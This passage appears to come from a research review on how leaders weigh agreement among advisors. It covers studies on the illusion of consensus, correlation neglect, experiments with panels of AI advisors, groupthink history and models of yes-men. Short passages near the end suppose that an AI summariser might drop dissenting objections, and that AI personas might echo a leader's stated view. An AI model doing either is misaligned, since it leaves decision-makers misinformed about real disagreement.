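Before the fourth experiment, readers said which kind of agreement they would find more believable. Half chose separate sources, a third said both were equally believable, and 16% chose the repeated source. Yousif and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of the two kinds, even among readers who had chosen separate sources. But this comparison included only 79 people, too few to rule out that the 6-point gap in the table was real. These readers may have partly discounted the repeated source, as they had said they would.

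The fifth experiment had a different result. Four students who each said they had seen a bear were far more convincing than one student cited in four articles, and that student was hardly more convincing in four articles than in one, though Yousif and colleagues found a small effect of repetition after trimming the extreme ratings. They suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims about things that are hard to know, such as economic forecasts. If all five of the minister's advisors trace the outbreak to one guard who saw sick travelers, the minister may well notice that there is only one witness. But if they all take the same forecast of the disease's spread from one institute, the minister is more likely to treat it as five opinions.

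### More repetitions and more claims

People may notice repetition more when they see more than four articles. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, tested this with mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. Participants first read one post for the crops and one against, and then three batches of three posts in favor. By the end, some had seen ten experts support the crops, while others had seen ten posts about the same expert.

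After the first batch, which had four posts in favor and one against, as in Yousif and colleagues' experiments, the two groups were about equally confident. As more posts arrived, the group reading about different experts grew more confident, while the other group's confidence leveled off. A second experiment, in which the experts opposed the crops, showed the same pattern more clearly. The two experiments included 278 people after exclusions. Connor Desai and colleagues excluded participants whose answers to memory questions suggested that they had mistaken one expert for several, so the result applies to people who noticed the repetition. After several posts, these people stopped giving weight to further repetition, but they kept the weight they had already given it.

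Averages also hide differences between people. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, had 75 people rate 60 claims before and after reading four posts about each. Unanimous posts from separate sources typically moved a person's rating about 23 points further than posts that split two against two. But on average, separate sources moved ratings only 2 points further than a shared source. Separate sources were reliably more convincing for 22% of participants, typically by about 9 points, while a shared source was more convincing by the same amount for 8%. The other 70% showed no clear preference.

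*How Convincing Is a Crowd* (Connor Desai and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the research with 78 participants, also found that most people were insensitive to whether sources were independent. Of the participants, 23% consistently preferred independent agreement. If leaders resemble them, about one in four or five would discount a panel whose members openly shared a source.

Alister and colleagues also tested Yousif and colleagues' explanation for the bear result, using claims that ranged from eyewitness reports to matters of taste. Unanimity was more persuasive when a claim seemed likely to have a true answer, but independence did not matter more for such claims. Another explanation is that readers of the economic articles doubted whether the experts were independent, since four economists may use the same data, while four students who report seeing a bear have clearly each seen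 it themselves.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Economists call the same mistake correlation neglect and have studied it with numbers, where the right answer can be calculated. Suppose four equally reliable forecasters predict next month's cases. The first predicts 400 and the other three predict 100 each, but before reporting, those three each average their own figure with the first forecaster's. The minister sees 400, 250, 250 and 250, which average about 288. A minister who knew what the forecasters had done could work out the original figures, which average 175.

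In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people count repeated information twice in this way. They scored participants on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median score was 0.68, which would give an estimate of about 252 in the minister's case. In a version with roughly double the earnings, the median was 0.65, so low stakes don't explain the mistake. In a simplified version, the median was 0.00, though individual scores varied widely.

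Most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants could do the necessary calculations but approached the problem wrongly when it was moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the overlap and the original figures changed their estimates a great deal. By contrast, having to identify the sources first hardly affected Yousif and colleagues' readers. This may be because people who notice an overlap between numbers can calculate the correction, while people who notice that four articles cite one economist still have to judge how much less to believe them. A leader reading written advice has to make the same kind of judgment.

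In paid experiments reported in Hossain and Okui's *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (2019), participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated information but undervalued weakly correlated information. A leader might therefore give too much weight to five personas of one model and too little to a well-chosen panel of different models.

### When repetition is evidence

Trusting people who agree is often reasonable. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier use simulations and mathematical arguments to show that when people make independent and unbiased estimates, those whose answers are close together tend to be more accurate and more competent. In six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain, participants drew this conclusion, but less strongly when the people who agreed shared a bias. In two of the experiments, the informants were fictional financial advisors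 who were either independent or shared a conflict of interest (Pfänder 2024). People may thus be better at discounting agreement that comes from a shared motive than agreement that comes from a shared source. A minister would probably discount the agreement of five advisors on learning that an aide had told them all what to recommend, but might not on learning that they had all read the same folder.

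Agreement based on one source can still be evidence if the people repeating the source's claim could have rejected it, as Coady argued about followers in general. Yousif and colleagues accept that readers may have imagined that even the students could have done so. Connor Desai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which participants wrote that a source seemed especially credible because so many people cited it. In the experiment by Alister and colleagues, every post explained how the source had persuaded the person who wrote the post, which made such a judgment even more plausible.

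The results show that people made little distinction between four experts and one expert who four other people chose to endorse, though the four experts would usually be better evidence. The results don't prove that everyone who trusted a repeated source was mistaken. There is even less reason to trust repetition from an AI panel whose members had no choice of source.

### Panels of three to five

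Most of these experiments used four supporting sources, so they apply quite directly to panels of three to five. In the first four experiments by Yousif and colleagues, one repeated source added between 70% and 92% as much confidence as four separate ones. The share appears to be about 90% in the figures from Alister and colleagues. On a question the decision-maker can't easily check, a small panel repeating one source is probably 70% to 90% as persuasive as a panel with separate sources. The share can be far lower when the panel plainly relies on a single eyewitness.

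There are still limits to what a small panel can convince a leader of. In the first experiment by Yousif and colleagues, readers' average rating started at about 57 out of 100, and four articles citing one expert raised it to about 70. Four different experts raised it only slightly further. If each expert were independent and right 70% of the time, three more in favor should have raised a probability of 57% to about 94%. The comparison is rough because ratings of agreement are not probabilities, but it suggests that people underrate independent agreement as well as overrate repetition. A panel that repeats one source would matter most to a leader who was already close to a decision.

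Readers of the economic articles could also see the expert's name in each one. A minister reading memos from five AI personas may see five job titles and no mention that the same model wrote them all, so the minister would have to suspect the repetition before discounting it.

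## Experiments on people advised by several AIs

People might trust five agreeing AI advisors less than they trust five agreeing humans. Someone who thinks of a language model as a search tool, or who assumes that all models learned from the same text, could read five matching answers as one answer repeated. Researchers have tested this by showing people several AI outputs at once and recording when they change their minds.

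### Panels of one, three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba studied the situation closest to the minister's. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each person 50 cases of one prediction task. Some participants judged from a short profile whether a person in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year. Others judged whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. On each case, participants made a prediction, read the AI advice and made a final prediction. In the main study, 260 of the participants had one, three or five advisors.

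The advisors were decision trees, simple models that make a prediction by checking the profile's features one at a time. They all came from one random forest, a collection of trees that each learned from a random portion of the same 500 cases. Tsuchiya and Baba kept only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%, and drew each participant's panel from these at random. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the features that had influenced it most. Participants therefore read what looked like reasoned advice from separate AIs, although the trees shared their training data and one language model wrote every explanation.

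Participants predicted more accurately with three advisors than with one on two of the tasks. On income, their final predictions were right 73.7% of the time with three advisors and 70.6% with one. On dating, the medians were about 68% and 64%. Accuracy on reoffending did not reliably differ between three advisors and one, and five advisors gave no reliable improvement over one on any task. Participants with larger panels were not reliably more likely to switch to the majority's answer.

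Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect. The table covers cases where a participant with three advisors at first disagreed with the majority.

| Task | Kept own correct answer, advisors unanimous | Kept own correct answer, advisors split | Switched to correct advice, advisors unanimous | Switched to correct advice, advisors split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
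| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Participants facing a unanimous panel gave up correct answers far more often, but they also accepted more corrections. They were more accurate after unanimous advice than before it on reoffending and dating, but not on income, perhaps because their first answers to the income cases were already good.

Tsuchiya and Baba let unanimity depend on the case and on which trees a participant drew, and the trees tended to agree on easier cases. If a profile describes a married manager with a degree who works 50 hours a week, all three trees may predict a high income, and a participant who first said otherwise may switch after noticing the degree, regardless of the number of advisors. Participants with a unanimous panel also read three explanations for the same answer, while the others read two for one answer and one for the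 other. The differences in the table therefore combine the effect of agreement with the effects of clearer cases and more one-sided arguments.

Even so, participants seem to have trusted unanimity too much on the income task. When all five trees contradicted a participant, the participant switched 88% of the time on average and ended up right 56% of the time. The trees were therefore right in at most 68% of these disputes, even if participants were wrong every time they held out. Five advisors who were each right 70% of the time, independently of one another and of the participant, would have been right in about 97% of them. (Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average across the tasks.) The figures come from at most 28 people, but the difference is large, and trees that learned from the same data would be expected to share mistakes.

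### The effect of one dissenter

In Asch's line experiments, people went along with the group much less when one other person disagreed with it. A single dissenting tree had a similar effect on two of Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks. On the reoffending task, participants who disagreed with the majority of a five-member panel switched 67% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 38% if it was split four to one. The rate fell from 65% to 42% on the dating task and from 88% to 74% on the income task, though the income difference could have been chance.

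But participants did not become reliably better at keeping their own correct answers. When predicting reoffending, they also adopted correct advice less often, 35% of the time instead of 68%, and their accuracy in disputes with the majority fell from 67% to 37%. The dissenter seems to have made them less likely to change their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. These comparisons have the same weakness as the earlier ones, since the cases on which the trees disagreed were probably harder.

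Participants' confidence also varied with how much the trees agreed. On a scale from 0 to 6, average confidence about income rose from 4.16 to 4.59 after unanimous advice from five trees. It fell from 3.79 to 3.17 when the trees split three to two.

Few participants reported feeling pushed. Average ratings of pressure from the AI ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and were no higher for panels than for a single advisor. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", while another felt obliged to go along. Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AI more intelligent than themselves, switched more often. Three of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, all in groups with panels, but chance alone would produce about one.

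In a second study, 88 people each had three advisors with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These participants were no more accurate than those with plain advisors, and no more likely to switch their answers. Whether the minister's personas agree may therefore matter more than whether they have names and portraits.

### Agreement that carried no information

Researchers can separate the effect of agreement from the effect of easy cases by choosing cases where agreement doesn't predict accuracy. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues did this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant saw 16 listings and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had supplied the correct answers.

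All the advice came from GPT-5.1, in three separate calls. The first assessed the price from photographs, the second from the car's specifications, and the third from both. Every participant saw the third assessment, and half also saw the first two. Mishra and colleagues selected the listings so that the third assessment was right 75% of the time whether or not the first two agreed.

| Partial assessments | What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
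|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Combined verdict only | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | All three outputs | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | Combined verdict only | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed | All three outputs | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Participants were more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong, when they saw that the assessments agreed. Seeing disagreement had almost no effect, although Mishra and colleagues had expected the display to be most useful in those cases. Participants may have assumed that the combined verdict had already resolved the disagreement. A leader who reads a merged answer alongside the panel members' separate answers could easily assume the same.

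Because the advice was usually right, following it more often raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on the listings where the assessments agreed. The same changes in behavior would have lowered accuracy if the advice had been right less than about 58% of the time. So if a leader's decisions improve after a panel is introduced, that is poor evidence that the leader can tell good advice from bad.

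The participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative here. Nobody told them which answers were correct as they went along, and agreement is often informative in ordinary use, as it was when fifteen models agreed on Colombian law. Their reaction was reasonable but mistaken. The rates for rejecting wrong advice are also based on only eight wrong listings in each half of the table. But the result is stronger evidence than Tsuchiya and Baba's that visible agreement itself influences people, because Mishra and colleagues compared people who saw the agreement with people who did not, on the same listings.

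### Agents that argue with the user

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. All participants heard the same prepared arguments, either from one agent or from several in turn. The number of apparent advisors therefore varied while the arguments stayed the same, which removes one of the difficulties with Tsuchiya and Baba's comparison.

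When the agents disagreed with them, people who talked to three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' position on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. The difference of 0.67 points is about an eighth of the scale's range. Five agents did not produce a reliably larger shift than one. Song and colleagues suggest that some people resisted because unanimous opposition from five agents felt like a threat to their freedom to decide. When the agents agreed with the participant, people who talked to five became more extreme in their views than people who talked to three, but not reliably more than people who talked to one.

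The participants' own accounts point to social pressure. One of the 31 people who talked to a single agent reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with four of those who talked to three agents and six of those who talked to five. The share who found opposing arguments convincing hardly varied (32%, 27% and 36%), and participants did not rate the larger groups as more informative. One person said the agents' agreement "made me feel like an outsider", and another compared them to a high school clique.

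Song and colleagues infer that people felt several agents' agreement as pressure but did not take it as evidence, perhaps because they think AI agents draw on the same data. If so, people already partly discount agreement among a panel of personas, as they should. But participants gave these reasons after the fact, and the setting encouraged them. A host agent announced that the others all agreed, which made the participant's disagreement visible to the group, whereas a minister reading five memos would have no such audience.

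The effects were also uneven, as the number of agents did not reliably affect how much people changed their opinions on self-driving cars. The group with five agents was about seven years younger on average than the others, and younger people in that group reported more pressure. This age difference may explain part of the increase from one agent to five.

Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the kind of question matters. Their tasks had right answers, while earlier work on societal issues asked for opinions. People may look for accuracy when a question has a right answer and for agreement with a group when it asks for an opinion. The minister's question has a part that can be answered correctly and a part that is a matter of opinion.

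### Majorities, dissenters and spreading dissent

In an experiment by Lee and Lee (2026), reported in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, 127 participants from Britain and the United States each discussed two questions with three GPT-4o agents. One was a question of fact, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and the other was a question of value, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip. The participants talked with the agents for four rounds and rated their opinion from −50 to +50 after each round.

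For a third of participants, all three agents opposed their initial view throughout. For another third, one agent opposed it and two supported it. For the rest, one agent opposed it at first, a second joined in the third round, and the last joined in the fourth. The table shows averages over the four rounds from Lee and Lee's statistical model, and the share of people who ever changed sides.

| Agents' position | Size of opinion change, facts | Movement away from first view, facts | Ever changed sides, facts | Size of opinion change, values | Ever changed sides, values |
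|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three opposed | 31 points | 12 points | 46% | 11 points | 12% |
| One opposed | 24 points | 13 points | 26% | 11 points | 9% |
| Opposition spread | 18 points | 3 points | 37% | 11 points | 9% |

On factual statements, people changed their ratings more when all three agents opposed them, but some of those changes were toward greater conviction. When the direction of change is taken into account, a single opposing agent moved people about as far as three did. The conditions did not differ reliably on this measure or in how many people changed sides. The agents opposed participants whether the participants were right or wrong, so moving toward the agents was not necessarily a mistake.

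The arrangement of the agents made almost no difference on questions of value. This is some reassurance that a unanimous panel could not quickly change how much weight the minister gives to separated families. But a short discussion of tipping is a weak test of whether a view like the minister's would change, and Song and colleagues found that opinions did shift on questions of public policy.

Lee and Lee (2026) give a shorter account of the same experiment in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*. They state the findings more strongly there, writing in the summary that majority agreement inflates confidence. In the full analysis, unanimous opposition changed people's confidence more than a lone opponent did midway through factual discussions, but it did not reliably raise confidence more than the other arrangements. By the end, people who had watched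 opposition spread were more confident than people who had faced one steady opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when nobody has added any. A leader who watches a panel debate until it is unanimous could get the same impression.

Participants tried to work out whether the agents were independent. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter was more likely to be independent. Others suspected that the responses were arranged when agents repeated one another or changed sides without giving a reason. One participant, whose agents all agreed, asked why "no one" was "raising a counterpoint". Such suspicion is useful, but it depended on how the agents sounded. Five personas with different vocabularies and concerns might arouse less suspicion while sharing just as many errors.

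### Too little trust in one AI

Other evidence suggests that people usually give AI advice too little weight. In the car experiment, participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of cases, and they were wrong to reject it more than twice as often as they were right. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed it, but the four groups were right on only 62% to 67% of listings. When Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had a single advisor and disagreed with it about whether someone would reoffend, they switched to its answer only a third of the time, although it was somewhat more accurate than they were.

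*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used data from an earlier experiment to compare the accuracy of people advised by an AI with the AI's own accuracy. In the experiment, 315 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, stated their confidence, consulted either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Overall accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but would have reached 88.4% by adopting its answers. Workers with Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

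Kong and colleagues describe a worker by two numbers. Trust is the weight the worker gives the AI's evidence, divided by the weight an ideal reasoner would give it. Awareness of overlap is 1 if the worker fully allows for the evidence they share with the AI, and 0 if the worker treats their evidence and the AI's as independent. An awareness of 0 is strict correlation neglect, the mistake the decision-maker makes in Amin and colleagues' model.

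Estimated trust was 0.285, so workers gave the AI a little over a quarter of the ideal weight. Someone who strictly neglects overlap gives the same weight to an AI that mostly repeats what they know as to one that brings new evidence. Kong and colleagues could test for this because the two AIs overlapped with workers to different degrees. Strict neglect fitted the data very badly, since forcing awareness to 0 multiplied the unexplained error in their estimates by 141. But the overlap was small, about 7% of the AI's evidence for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so the data cannot show how close the workers came to full awareness.

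The estimate of trust probably makes workers look more stubborn than they were. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly over as many as 50 runs, but a worker saw one reply and could not know that rate. The workers' caution also reduced their accuracy only modestly. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right would have raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who could read the reply and judge its reasoning.

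People can also like advice without acting on it. In the experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found a language model's advice much more convincing than a human's, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet neither kind of advice changed their behavior when they had an incentive to decide well, and people who received advice were not reliably more confident than people who received none.

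A decision-maker can distrust each AI and still give too much weight to a unanimous panel. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched their answers 33% to 54% of the time, depending on the task, when a single advisor disagreed with them, and 65% to 88% of the time when all five members of a panel did. Some of that increase was justified, because the unanimous cases were easier.

### Overlap with the leader and overlap among advisors

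Each worker in Kong and colleagues' study consulted one AI, so the result does not show that people recognize simulated unanimity. They measured the overlap between the AI's information and what the worker already knew. In a panel, one advisor's evidence can also overlap with another's.

Advice can repeat what the decision-maker already knows without repeating other advice, and the reverse can also happen. A minister who has read the folder learns little from a single advisor's assessment of it. A minister who has not read it but consults five advisors who have hears the same new evidence five times. The first minister needs to remember what was in the folder, while the second needs to find out what the advisors read, which may be much harder to tell from their memos.

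Low trust can partly compensate for counting the same source several times. Suppose the minister starts undecided and consults copies of one source that is right 70% of the time. The minister's confidence should then be 70%, however many copies there are. If the minister treats the copies as independent but gives each the weight that Kong and colleagues estimated, three copies lead to 67% confidence, which is nearly right. Five lead to 77%, and twenty to 99%.

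People probably do not add up advice so mechanically. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, participants who disagreed with a unanimous panel switched only 2 to 11 percentage points more often when it had five members than when it had three. Song and colleagues found no steady increase from three agents to five. If three advisors are enough to produce most of the effect, twenty may be little more persuasive than five.

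### Leaders, stakes, time and disclosure

None of these studies tested people who run governments or companies. Most participants were online workers or volunteers from survey panels, and Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers. A minister has more practice at weighing advice than most of these participants and more reason to suspect an advisor's motives, but less time to examine each case.

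The participants also had little to lose, since researchers paid them a few dollars or pounds for taking part and no defendant's freedom depended on their answers. Tsuchiya and Baba reminded people judging reoffending that such predictions matter in real courts, and these participants relied on the advice less than those judging income did. But the tasks differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the reminder. Baron's experiment with human groups suggests that higher stakes could make people rely more on others when a question is hard.

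Each experiment lasted a single session, usually less than an hour. Over several weeks, a leader might notice that the same five advisors never disagree and begin to discount them, or might come to rely on them after a run of good advice on easy questions. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants learned the correct answers only during practice, and Mishra and colleagues' participants received no feedback on their decisions, so neither group could learn from a panel's record.

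None of these researchers gave people identical advice from a panel and told only some of them that one model had produced it all. Mishra and colleagues call for experiments that vary the independence of the sources. They also cite earlier work in which people treated dependent sources as independent confirmation even after researchers had told them that only independent support should count. Lee and Lee's suspicious participants give some reason to expect a better result with AI. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officials the same five memos on a border closure and telling only one group that a single model wrote them. If both groups became equally confident, telling the minister where the memos came from would not be enough.

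## Case and field studies of leaders and their advisors

Unlike the participants in the experiments on AI panels, a president or chief executive can promote or dismiss advisors, and the advisors know it. Evidence about such leaders comes from histories of government decisions, surveys of executives, and experiments that measure or increase people's sense of power.

### Groupthink

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that able advisors had approved disastrous policies because members of a close group can want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. He drew this theory from four American decisions: concentrating on training instead of defense at Pearl Harbor in 1941, crossing the 38th parallel in Korea in 1950, invading Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and escalating the Vietnam War between 1964 and 1967. He contrasted these with the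 Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, which he thought the advisors had handled well. A second edition in 1982 added the Watergate cover-up.

By then Janis had listed seven conditions that made groupthink more likely. The group is cohesive, cut off from outside experts, and made up of people with similar views. Its leader promotes a preferred solution, and it has no methodical way to reach decisions. Its members are under stress and have low self-esteem. According to Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, they also have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

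Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group can't fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who dissents, and take silence for agreement, so everyone believes the group is unanimous. Some act as "mindguards", keeping unwelcome information from the leader and the group.

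In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, had opposed the plan in memos but said little against it in meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside, said the president had made up his mind, and told him not to push the matter further.

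In October 1962, many of the same people advised Kennedy on what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba. This time he stayed away from some of the meetings so that they would speak more freely. The advisors consulted outside experts and split into groups that wrote rival plans and criticized each other's. They settled on a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis gave much of the credit to the procedure, since it had changed much more than the people had.

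*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a reanalysis in which Clark McCauley divided the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions. The advisors first agreed quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink, and then carefully weighed what form it should take. In four of the six decisions he classed as groupthink, McCauley found that the advisors believed what they were saying. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some agreed in public while disagreeing in private. Kennedy could have learned about such doubts by questioning his advisors one at a time. A minister who separately questions five personas of one model may find no hidden disagreement, because there may be none.

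### Tests of the theory

Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, carried out the most thorough test of groupthink on historical cases. They took published accounts of ten decisions and, for each account, sorted a fixed set of statements by how well each one described the group. They then compared the results with the pattern of a perfect example of groupthink and with patterns for other kinds of good and bad decision-making.

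Tetlock and colleagues' results supported Janis's classification of his seven cases and his suggestion that Neville Chamberlain's cabinet showed groupthink when it appeased Nazi Germany. Janis had also suspected groupthink in two other failures, the 1975 rescue of the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, but in both the advisors behaved more like a careful group than a groupthink one. Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how strongly the parts of the theory were linked. Faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted the pursuit of agreement, which in turn predicted the symptoms of groupthink and poor decision-making. Cohesion and a stressful situation predicted little.

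These results depend on accounts by historians and journalists who knew how each decision turned out. After a disaster, writers have more reason to look for suppressed doubts, and participants have more reason to recall having had doubts.

Choosing cases because they failed also makes it hard to tell whether unanimous decisions fail more often than others. Suppose a historian studies 20 failed decisions and finds that the advisors were unanimous in 16. If they were also unanimous in 64 of 80 successful decisions, then 20% of decisions failed whether the advisors agreed or not. If they were unanimous in only 16 of the 80 successes, half of the unanimous decisions failed, compared with 6% of the others. The historian can't tell these situations apart without studying the successes. Janis made a start by including two successes, but he selected those too, so they can't show how common unanimity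 is among successful decisions.

Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth examined 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 and found that outcomes were worse for the United States when the president's group made more decision-making errors, such as searching poorly for information. This supports the last link in groupthink theory, from poor decision-making to bad outcomes, although groups can search poorly for reasons other than groupthink. *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) compared the top teams of seven large American companies when each was succeeding and when it was failing. The failing teams looked more like Janis's groupthink groups, but successful teams were often cohesive and had strong, opinionated leaders. Some failing teams argued until they split into factions, so an advisory group can also have too much disagreement.

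Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight. Esser reviewed eleven, most of which gave small groups an invented decision to make. Cohesion again had weak or inconsistent effects, and in several experiments cohesive groups censored themselves less than others did. Leaders had clearer effects. In Carrie Leana's experiment, groups had to decide which employees to lay off. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's, though their members agreed with it less in private than members of other groups did. In another experiment, groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer of the facts that Matie Flowers had given to individual members.

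Turner and Pratkanis were more critical of groupthink theory. They counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, none of which supported the full chain from conditions to symptoms to poor decisions. Few experiments found that the decisions were worse, so a directive leader may narrow a discussion without harming its result. Turner and Pratkanis thought the theory had become popular because it was intuitively appealing, and found it ironic that people had accepted a theory about conformity so uncritically. More than a decade later, Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

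The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a leader who announces a preference is likely to hear fewer facts and alternatives, especially from a group without a sound procedure. This can happen even if the group is not close-knit.

### What an AI panel lacks and what it can reproduce

AI advisors have no friendships to protect and no position to lose. Schlesinger had to keep working with the people he might have contradicted, whereas a persona's role ends when the minister closes the session. An AI panel might even be a cure for groupthink if groupthink depended mainly on loyalty among members and fear of exclusion, but the conditions that such a panel lacks are mostly those with the weakest empirical support.

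| Condition in Janis's theory | Evidence from human groups | Counterpart in an AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak or mixed | None |
| Stress and low self-esteem | Weak or little tested | None |
| A leader who promotes a solution | Fairly consistent | The leader's view, stated in the question |
| No methodical procedure | Some support | A request for a recommendation without alternatives |
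| Isolation from outside experts | Predictive in McCauley's cases, mixed in one experiment | The same folder for every advisor |
| Similar members | Predictive in McCauley's cases | One model behind every persona |

A model that merges the panel's answers can also act as a mindguard by leaving out an objection, as Robert Kennedy tried to do with Schlesinger's. The leader may then wrongly believe that the advisors were unanimous.

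None of this shows that AI panels suffer from groupthink. In Janis's theory, the conditions lead to groupthink by making members want to agree. Models that read the same folder can agree without that motive. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had copies of a model debate, some converged in a way that resembled conformity, but this doesn't show that the cause was the same as in people.

Bénabou's *Groupthink* presents an economic model in which people dread bad news about their future and may choose to ignore it. If their colleagues' denial makes things worse for everyone, the truth becomes more painful and ignoring it more tempting, so denial spreads without any pressure to conform. This could happen among the minister's staff, who, unlike the AI advisors, have pensions at stake in the minister's policy. They may pass on the panel's reassuring answers and lose interest in the rest.

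### Advisors who watch the ruler

In some of the groupthink cases, members had little attachment to one another. Bertram Raven found that loyalty to President Nixon, rather than closeness among its members, held the Watergate group together. Paul 't Hart reached a similar conclusion about the Iran–Contra affair, in which President Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran. He described their behavior as "anticipatory compliance" with what they thought Reagan wanted.

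Advisors who flatter a ruler, or whoever else holds power, watch that person and may not care what the other advisors think. Separating the advisors should therefore weaken groupthink but not flattery, because each can still guess what the ruler wants to hear. Running five AI models in isolation does not protect a minister from flattery either if each model receives the minister's stated opinion with the question.

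A well-known story of staged agreement at court concerns Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second emperor of China's Qin dynasty. In 207 BC, Zhao Gao wanted to seize power but was not sure the other officials would obey him, so he tested them by presenting the emperor with a deer and calling it a horse. The emperor laughed at the mistake and asked the people around him what the animal was. Some kept quiet, some called it a horse to please Zhao Gao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who had said it was a deer punished on false charges, and the officials grew afraid of him. Soon afterwards he forced the emperor to kill himself.

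The historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, gives both this account and a different one in his *Records of the Grand Historian*. In the second, every attendant says the animal is a horse. The emperor decides that he must be confused, sends for a diviner, and withdraws to a park to purify himself. Sima Qian wrote under the dynasty that replaced the Qin, and the story may have been embellished as it was retold.

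The two versions use the same trick differently. In the first, Zhao Gao tests the courtiers, and the emperor's opinion hardly matters. In the second, unanimity makes the emperor distrust his own eyes, as it did some of Asch's students. The number of people who say "horse" isn't evidence about the animal in either version, but the emperor can at least look at it, whereas the minister can't look at an outbreak across the border.

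### Why advisors say yes

A boss can end up with flatterers without being vain. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that wants a worker to investigate a question but can't observe how hard the worker tries. The boss has a rough opinion, so the firm can check the work by comparing the worker's report with that opinion and paying more when they are close. This gives the worker a reason to investigate, because a careful investigator's findings will usually be close to the opinion of a reasonably informed boss, but it also gives the worker a reason to guess what the boss thinks.

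A simple version of this reasoning shows how much information the boss loses. Suppose an official estimates next month's cases at *x* and guesses that the minister's own estimate is *h*. Let *A* be the error variance of the official's estimate, *B* that of the minister's, and *C* that of the official's guess about the minister. If the errors are unrelated, the official has no other information, and pay depends on coming close to the minister's estimate, the best report is

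*wh* + (1 − *w*)*x*, where *w* = (*A* + *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

If the three variances are equal, *w* is 2/3. An official who has found evidence of 100 cases but thinks the minister expects 400 will then report 300. If the official knows exactly what the minister thinks, *C* is 0 and *w* is 1, so the report just repeats the minister's opinion.

A minister who understands all this can allow for the official's shading but can't fully undo it, because the minister doesn't know how accurately the official guessed. With equal variances, the estimate the minister can recover from the report has five times the error variance of the official's honest estimate. Combining an honest estimate with the minister's own would have halved the variance of the minister's error, but the shaded report reduces it by only a sixth.

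The same incentive can make independent investigators look unanimous. Suppose five officials work separately and find 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 cases. If they all guess that the minister expects 400, they will report between 300 and 367. The minister then sees five similar figures, all fairly close to the expected 400.

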